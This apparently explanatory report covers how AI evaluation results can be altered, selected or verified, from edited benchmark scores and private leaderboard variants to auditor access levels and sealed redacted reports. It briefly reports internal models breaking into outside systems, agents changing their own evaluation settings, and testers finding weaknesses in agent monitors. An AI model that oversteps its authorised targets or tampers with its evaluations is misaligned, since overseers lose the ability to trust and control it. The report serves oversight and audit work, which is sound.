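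Anthropic's prototype is real progress, since Sharif wrote in a draft standard for signing outputs that no production system ties each output to a model version and its training data. However, Anthropic built the prototype to protect itself from intruders. The update gives no error rate and doesn't mention signatures that customers could check, so a regulator would still have to take Anthropic's word for which model answered.

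### When a changed system needs a new evaluation

Repeating a full evaluation after every change would be impractical. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh one, and measuring how often the outcome changes:

D = Pr[old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome]

If an update changes the lender's decision for 20 of its 2,000 test applicants, D is 0.01. In the worst case, all 20 changes widen the gap between groups A and B, which then grows by 20/1,000, or 0.02. With two groups of equal size, the gap on those applicants cannot grow by more than 2D. A regulator could use this limit without seeing any individual decisions. The limit is looser for small groups. If only 100 of the applicants are over 60, the same 20 changes could move their approval rate by 0.20.

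D is less useful for chatbots, whose answers vary even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2023 study in which two OpenAI models gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. An update that raised the rate of harmful answers from one in 1,000 to one in 100 could go unnoticed amid this variation. *RADE* also warns that D misses changes in an answer's content if its type, such as "answer" or "refuse", stays the same.

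Evaluators should therefore repeat the full safety tests after any change that could plausibly affect safety. Further training is one such change, because Ansari concludes that it can remove safeguards built into a model, although filters outside the model may survive. Adding tools is another, since a model of modest ability can become much more capable with tools and memory. After a change in precision, it seems reasonable to compare answers first, which takes less work, and run the full tests only if the answers differ noticeably.

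*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers use "compatibility gates", automatic tests that block an update until it meets set standards for safety and performance. The gates work only if the provider keeps the old version available until the update passes.

A record therefore needs to cover the whole system. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that customers use a particular company's service at a particular time, which the model's name doesn't identify. They counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. They work for a business that compares such services and did not test which companies used the genuine weights, but the studies of hosts and resellers support their argument.

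The main objection to recording the whole system is that companies change prompts and filters so often that the record would soon be out of date, and that publishing the filters would help attackers. Separate commitments for the weights, precision, settings, system prompt, tools, filters and routing rules would largely solve both problems. The contents would stay secret, and if only the system prompt changed, an evaluator could see that and decide what to retest.

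Checking a model's weights does not show that every request reaches that model. *Test Before You Deploy* cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of a service's requests. If the tested model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an untested one to 2%, sending 16% of requests to the untested model would raise the overall rate to 0.4%, even though the hash of the tested model would still match.

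## Cases of altered, selected and misleading results

### Scores edited after publication

Companies change their published results as well as their deployed models. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post, withdrew the post soon afterwards, and republished it that afternoon with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traced the changes through copies in a web archive.

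| | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Around 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hard mathematics, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Hard mathematics, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| In-house cybersecurity test, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that the fixes gave its best estimate of how the available models perform, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Variation of that size could explain why a mathematics score of about 80% changed, but it is a weaker explanation for the hallucination rate, which is itself only a few percent. According to two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, the system card (OpenAI's technical report on the model) doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't check whether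 4.2% and 2% differ by more than chance. With two independent runs of 475 questions each, the gap would just reach the 95% margin of error. With 100 questions per run, the gap would be about two answers.

The edits don't look like a consistent attempt to make Astra look better. Raising Sol's cybersecurity score from 5.5% to 11.5% made Astra's improvement look smaller, and OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test. OpenAI later said that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was considering restoring the 5.5%.

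If OpenAI had registered each version in a transparency log, readers would not have had to rely on someone saving the page. The fifth and sixth archive copies are about two hours apart, so any version that appeared only between them is lost. Web archives also can't capture a lender's report to its regulator, which never appears on the web.

A log would still not have shown which number was right. To judge that, readers need the reason for each change, which an engineer quoted by Forlini wants companies to give whenever they revise a score. Test settings can affect a score far more than noise does. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the test organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

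### Edited policies and system cards

A safety policy often sets the pass mark for an evaluation, so changing the policy can change whether a score counts as a pass. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

Outsiders usually notice such edits by comparing old and new copies. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments from its transparency pages, including one on research into bias and discrimination, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. One of Anthropic's founders then said the company still intended to honour them, People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments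 To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). OpenAI had earlier removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without announcing it. According to an article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, the deletion was part of a larger rewrite, which OpenAI said would make the policy clearer.

Sometimes a company discloses a change where few people will look. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised Anthropic's version-history page for not highlighting a change to an early promise. A later update to the article added that a marked-up PDF linked from the page did discuss the change.

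Most edits are harmless. Google DeepMind says in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it may update its cards, for example to add new evaluations. ConductAtlas (2026), a monitoring service that stores hashed copies of such documents, counted 251 changed sentences in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 between 8 and 14 July. The changes were mostly to spacing, punctuation and page layout, and the safety findings did not appear to change. Anthropic had also added a changelog. In September the service flagged OpenAI's GPT-5 card because OpenAI had replaced a link to an article about a security incident, but the safety text was unchanged.

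A hash of the whole document changes whether someone moves a comma or halves the reported hallucination rate, so it can't show whether an edit was important. Developers could solve this by putting the scores, settings and pass marks in a small separate file with its own hash. An unexplained change to that file would then deserve attention.

### Late results and borrowed results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was on the way, but Google had not published the card a week later, according to Fortune (2025). Google may well have done the tests on time. It could have proved that the results existed by the release date, without revealing them, by registering a hash of the report beforehand.

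Another case concerns whether the released model was the one evaluated. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done additional safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that Deep Think users had already been getting the new model.

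She may be right, but the scores aren't enough to tell, because the same weights can score much higher in a mode that reasons for longer. If Google had published a commitment to the weights with each evaluation and each release, outsiders could have compared the two commitments. They would still have needed evidence that the service ran those weights.

Gallagher also describes a case in which nobody concealed anything. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't cover coding models. Readers could see the conflict from the published score, so a better record would have helped only by fixing in advance which models the rule covered. A later xAI model scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but comparing it with the limit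 makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) On a test of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 52%, so that model may also have been over the limit.

Some results are never published. The Midas Project says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over AI, but did not publish them for its Astra releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A log of finished reports can show that one is missing only if someone has also recorded which reports were due and when.

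### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its rankings influence customers and the press. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few favoured companies could test many private versions of a model and keep the scores they didn't like off the leaderboard. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

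Suppose an unfit model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. In the lender's case, that is roughly the chance that a model with a true gap of 0.087 shows 0.05 or less on 2,000 fresh applicants. If a developer tries 27 unfit variants independently, then

Pr[at least one passes] = 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If the developer runs similar variants on the same questions, they tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one unfit variant passes is lower. To bring the overall risk back to 5%, the evaluator would have to make the test strict enough that each unfit variant passes only 0.19% of the time, which it can do only if it knows there were 27 tries.

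Singh and colleagues measured the effect of luck directly by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The Arena's scores translate into chances of winning a vote:

Pr[A beats B] = 1/(1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. Each copy's margin of error was about 21 points, which implies that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. An extra 21 points is a small advantage in votes, but enough to pass several rivals.

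The simulated gains were larger, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Either figure is well above what luck alone would give, so much of the gain must come from real differences between variants. Two different versions of another model, for example, scored 38 points apart. Choosing the better of two products is ordinary development, but the rest of the gain is misleading because readers see the best score and assume it is typical.

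It is also unclear how Meta used its 27 scores. Trask and colleagues write that the company published the top scorer, but Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but they disclosed this and published their method. Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's results by testing an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini recounts.

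A log with an entry for every submission would have exposed the number of variants and any quiet removals. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to users without notice, while its official list of retired models had 47 names.

### Leaked test questions

A model can also score well because it saw the questions in training. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how much this exposure raises scores. They trained small language models from scratch on text containing zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, then tested them on the same problems.

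Models that had seen ten or fewer copies of the problems scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Scores fell to almost zero when the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, which is strong evidence that the models had memorised the solutions and could not do the mathematics.

The dose of a hundred copies was large, at about 140 million tokens. That is 2% of the text used to train the largest of these models (344 million parameters) and a fifth of the text used to train the smallest. An accidental leak would rarely make up that much of a leading model's training data. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and a single copy made the models better at predicting the exact solutions, even where their scores didn't change. Because only one model was trained for each combination of size and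 dose, the results don't show how many copies a much larger model would need.

Leaked test questions don't always raise scores noticeably. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed leaked questions from three speech tests and compared the resulting accuracy with accuracy after removing the same number of questions at random. The effect was significant for one training mixture on one test, and the paper concludes that leakage had no major effect overall.

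Signing a contaminated score does not reveal the leak. Dated entries can rule out a leak if they show that the developer committed to the model's weights before the evaluator wrote or drew the questions. The theorem on fresh data requires the same order. For an existing test, the evaluator could report a second score on reworded questions. Another warning sign is a sharp drop in score when a model chooses words more randomly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about two for lightly contaminated ones.

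Widely used scoring software had a bug that gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. A proof of computation would have confirmed the wrong score, because the stated code did produce it. Running the correct answers through the grader first takes little effort, and evaluators could include the result in every record.

### What a low rate of harmful answers means

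In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes this and other such incidents. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time.

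The comparison is good evidence of improvement on this test, provided both models ran under the same conditions. Even with 25 tasks, a fall from 12 failures to none would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Despite the zero failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% if there were 100 tasks. OpenAI also designed the test in response to one incident, so a good score is better evidence about the risk of a similar incident than about the risk of a different one.

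Rates of harmful answers have other weaknesses. They usually count every harmful answer equally, so a model that insults ten users in 1,000 looks ten times worse than one that gives a single user in 1,000 a working recipe for poison. If the grader misses 40% of harmful answers, a true rate of 1% appears as 0.6%. A model can also score zero by refusing everything. A low rate describes results for the particular prompts, grader and definition of harm used. Judging whether the model is safe requires separate results for the most serious harms and for deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

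### When fairness measures disagree

Fairness scores have a similar problem. The lender's model shows a gap on demographic parity and none on equal opportunity, and the same 2,000 decisions support two further comparisons:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 52% | 47% |
| Approved, among those who repaid | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, among those who didn't repay | 10% | 14% |
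| Didn't repay, among those approved | 8% | 15% |

On the last two rows the model seems more lenient towards group B, the group that the first row suggests it disadvantages.

The lender can't remove the disagreement by adjusting the model slightly. To equalise the approval rates, it could approve 50 more people in group B. If all 50 would repay, the approval rate among repayers in group B rises to 90%, and equal opportunity fails. If none of them would repay, equal opportunity still holds, but the lender now approves 24% of the non-repayers in group B, and 23% of the borrowers it approves there default. As long as 60% of group A repay and only 50% of group B do, a lender that approves repayers more readily than non-repayers can equalise both the overall approval rates and the approval rates among repayers only by approving non-repayers at a higher rate in group B than in group A.

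The right fairness measure depends on what people think a lender owes its applicants, and cryptography cannot determine that. A lender that chooses the measure after seeing the results can publish the most flattering one, with a valid signature and a correct proof.

### Logs beyond the model's reach

Some models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related subject in its section on "metagaming". According to OpenAI, agents under evaluation at the company changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

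Evaluators now have to protect records from the tested model as well as from the usual threats, dishonest developers and outside attackers. If a model can write to the log or control the program that signs the results, the signature proves little. The log should run on separate machines, under accounts and keys that the model can't use. The test machine should send entries to outsiders as the test proceeds, so that an intruder can't rewrite the copies they already hold. The evaluator should also register a hash of the settings before the run and have a separate machine measure the settings during and after it.

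Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had changed several safety practices and was rewriting its main safety framework.

Records can also be wrong about test conditions without anyone tampering with them. In a set of evaluations with an outside partner, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online, and three models got into the systems of three real organisations. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, and Anthropic found them in late July by reviewing the full transcripts it had kept. A signed copy of the prompt would have preserved a false description of the test. Measuring the machines' network connections could have exposed the error in April.

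### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has faced the problem of selective results for much longer. Since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that nobody registered before enrolling patients. An AI evaluator could use a transparency log in the same way:

1. Before the run, the developer and evaluator register a plan. It contains commitments to the model and settings, the audit set or the rule for drawing it, the scoring code, the number of attempts, the main measure and the pass mark.
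2. The log's operator gives the run a number. The developer can't assign its own numbers, because it could give the same one to several runs and keep the best.
3. The evaluator registers the outcome under that number, whether the model passed or failed, the software crashed or somebody stopped the run.
4. Any later correction becomes a new entry with a reason, and the old entry stays.

A reader who sees a pass under number 27 can then ask about the other 26 runs. Kamimura proposed this kind of accounting for single requests. Applied to whole tests, it requires exactly one outcome for every run that starts. A plan would also have fixed the lender's choice of fairness measure and the harness for a test like ARC-AGI-3. Developers could still report other measures if they labelled them as additions.

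Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for the Arena, including permanent publication of every score and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Compulsory publication could make safety worse if developers test less for fear of embarrassing results. It seems better to separate exploratory tests from those that support a release. Developers could log exploratory tests as hashes and reveal the contents only to an auditor, while the release tests would be public from the start.

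### Unregistered tests

A log cannot stop a developer from copying its model to another machine and testing it there. How much this matters depends on what the developer gains by doing so.

Secret practice runs do little to help a developer pass by luck if the official cases are fresh and each model gets one official attempt. If a developer has 27 unfit variants and picks its favourite using its own questions, that variant still has only a 5% chance of passing the official test. If the developer could submit all 27 and keep the best official score, its chance would be 75%, so the evaluator has to limit official attempts by developer as well as by model. Keeping the official prompts in an enclave helps because nobody can then run the official test without the evaluator's knowledge.

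Hidden unfavorable results are harder to detect. The lender that privately found a gap of 0.15 between older and younger applicants gains by leaving that test unregistered, and no rule about fresh cases or official attempts will reveal it. Accounting for computing time is also unlikely to expose a hidden test, because a safety test of 1,000 prompts at 1,000 tokens each uses a million tokens, one millionth of the traffic of a company that processes a trillion. A system that signs every output, like the one Anthropic now uses for its internal traffic, could at least leave traces for an investigator to search.

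The remaining deterrents depend on people. A developer could be required to sign a statement that it has disclosed every relevant test. A single leaked message or employee's testimony would then prove the statement false. An auditor with access to internal job records could also compare them with the registry. Internal access can help check published claims too. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded that one of the company's risk reports had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research.

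## What auditors with inside access find and can publish

If the lender never registers its comparison of older and younger applicants, readers of the log cannot tell that the comparison exists. An auditor who can read the lender's job records and question its analysts is much more likely to find it. Some people who work on AI oversight therefore think that trustworthy results depend mainly on independent experts with deep access to the company.

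### The case for access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to examine companies' confidential safety and security material and publish conclusions, as auditors of company accounts do. They accept that companies have good reasons to keep many of the details confidential, and they think most outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway, so publishing more would only partly help. They also don't want the public to rely on companies "checking their own homework".

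They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still misjudge the risk. A company might control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal model with broader permissions. Or it might protect its public service but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. In both cases, a cryptographic proof of the chatbot's test score would be valid but would not reveal the risk.

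Brundage works at AVERI, the non-profit that took part in the Gemini pilots, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which also assess AI companies. Their employers would gain from more auditing, which is a reason to treat their estimates of cost and feasibility with some caution, though it doesn't affect the merits of their argument.

### Four levels of assurance

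Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit could have caught.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
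| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also samples of training logs, records of computing use, internal safety arguments and interviews across the company | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, policies that staff don't follow | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
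| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The main divide is between the second and third levels. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's own evaluations and checking that customers get the model it examined. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. The auditor tries to work without that assumption only at the two highest levels.

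Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI companies (those within about a year of the state of the art) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. The last weakness in the table looks less remote than it probably did in January, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

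### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit, "employee-like access". Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Much like Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic reasons that publishing some information would help attackers or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators and has them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

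In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors, which are outside organisations that work within the company on an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Testers with inside access had already found problems before these agreements. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

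### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster improvement leaves less time to test each model.

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

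METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks.

| | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
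| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, so it understates the estimate's uncertainty. METR subjectively estimates that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for one jump and no lasting change in pace. The inside data on unreleased models makes that much harder to argue. METR also learned when each model became available to employees, so it could put Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones.

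The auditors needed judgement as well as access. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and Brinsa adds that even an experiment that is quick to prepare may have to wait for a training run. A signed copy of the poll would have preserved the figure but wouldn't have helped anyone interpret it.

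METR had taken the same approach in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

The November assessment falls somewhere between the first two of the four levels, even though METR got more access than it had expected. It lasted long enough for AAL-2 and included interviews, but it focused on two questions and involved no direct testing of the models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. AAL-2 calls for records of that kind.

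### Redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to state which conclusions depended on it.

METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where noted.

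Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so reading it might also have made outsiders less sure. The main problem with the redactions is that outsiders can't tell whether the hidden evidence would strengthen or weaken their confidence.

### The August risk report

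In August, Anthropic published its own risk report, in which it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was a factor just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

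METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

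Anthropic's public wording was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but it understated how close the company was to the threshold. METR's benchmark estimate two months later had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to usefully distinguish 1.97 from 2. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

A signature on the August report would not have revealed any of this. It would have been valid, because Anthropic did write the report and nobody had altered it. A receipt from a transparency log would have correctly shown that the report existed in August. Signing the private version too would have given outsiders a second hash that didn't match the first, but no way to tell whether the difference was important. Noticing the problem required a person who could read both versions and understood why a factor of two mattered.

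### Earlier studies of auditors

Several studies asked auditors about their work before companies offered access on this scale and are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in AI auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found no widely used standard for what counted as an audit, which made it hard to check a company's claim that its product had been audited.

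Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners for a 2024 study and compared their needs with the available tools. Many of the tools helped auditors run evaluations, but far fewer helped them discover harms or hold a company to account afterwards. In the same year Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in audits of hiring software in New York City. Auditors there struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and the rules didn't clearly define an independent auditor.

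None of these samples is large, and most of the auditors worked on narrower systems than today's leading language models. METR's experience suggests that access has improved greatly at one company, but it doesn't show that the other auditors' problems have gone away, and a small firm auditing the lender would probably still face them.

### Who pays and who chooses

A long-standing objection to private auditing is that an auditor who depends on a client for income will hesitate to criticise it. METR avoids the simplest form of this problem because it is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it evaluates (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though it does accept free use of their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it can afford to lose a client.

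METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that criticising their redactions could affect whether they do. One member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and at AAL-3 they would forbid auditors to take payment from the company they audit.

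The company also chooses its auditor, and can pick a friendly one. The best evidence that this matters and that regulators can fix it comes from pollution audits in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with 473 factories in Gujarat. Ordinarily each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

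The researchers changed pay, selection and checking together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. It's also easier to measure smoke from a chimney a second time than to repeat an eleven-week study of a research laboratory. Even so, the experiment supports the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for an official body that sets standards for auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Laws that require independent audits could still let companies choose their auditors.

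### Conclusions without evidence

Some people in the field object to heavy redaction even when they trust the auditor. One is Cotra, who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in her own name. She thinks it's too early to focus on verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

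Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If so, publishing them might increase the risk that METR was studying. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary to the public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to demand the full version.

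How much the missing evidence matters depends on the question. If an auditor confirms that the lender ran its fairness test on 2,000 applicants, readers don't need to see the applicants' files, because any competent auditor would reach the same answer. The missing evidence matters more when the question is what causes faster AI research, because experts who see the same data disagree. Cotra's argument applies best to that sort of question, which is also where Anthropic redacted the most.

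### Scarce staff and the risk of leaks

METR's assessment took 2.5 people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and focused on two questions about one company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. Doing one study of this size in each category at five companies every year would take 550 person-weeks, or about 12 people working full time. That is a small number, but few people can interpret the data, and AI companies want to hire them, as the job offer to METR's team member illustrates. Using METR at both Anthropic and OpenAI also means that a mistake in its methods could affect both.

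Each additional auditor is another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and devices, but this gives the company more opportunity to watch them.

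### A redacted report with a sealed original

Cryptography can't decide whether a redaction is justified. It can show that the public report matches the full one everywhere except at the marked gaps. The method combines commitments with a Merkle tree:

1. The auditor divides the full report into short numbered passages and picks a long random number rᵢ for each. The seal for passage i is Lᵢ = Hash(i, rᵢ, passageᵢ).
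2. The auditor combines the seals into a single root, signs it and registers it in a transparency log before the company reviews the draft.
3. The company marks the passages it wants to hide. The auditor publishes the others with their random numbers, and only the seals of the hidden ones.
4. Readers recompute the seals of the visible passages, combine them with the published seals and compare the result with the root in the log.

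For a report of four passages with the third hidden, a reader computes L₁, L₂ and L₄, takes L₃ from the public version and checks that

Root = Hash(Hash(L₁, L₂), Hash(L₃, L₄))

As in any commitment, the random numbers stop a competitor from guessing a short hidden passage, such as the figure 1.97. A regulator or court that later receives the passage and r₃ can confirm that the passage is the original text. Software for digital credentials already hides individual fields in a similar way, using the IETF format SD-JWT.

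Anthropic could have sealed its private August report this way. Readers would then have seen a gap if it had hidden the sentence about plausibly exceeding two, and any reworded passage would have failed the check. They would still have needed METR to explain why the hidden text mattered, but not to confirm that the rest was unchanged.

The auditor must register the report before the company reviews it, because otherwise they could agree to soften a finding and register the softer version. Companies should still be able to correct factual errors. The auditor can register the corrected report as a new entry, with a reason for the correction, so that a regulator with both versions can see what changed. The dates in the log would also show how long a report was held before publication, which is useful when a company such as OpenAI can request delays.

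The auditor could also attach a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden figure lies in some range, such as between 1.5 and 2.5. The company may consider even the range too revealing, and someone still has to judge whether the figure measures anything important.

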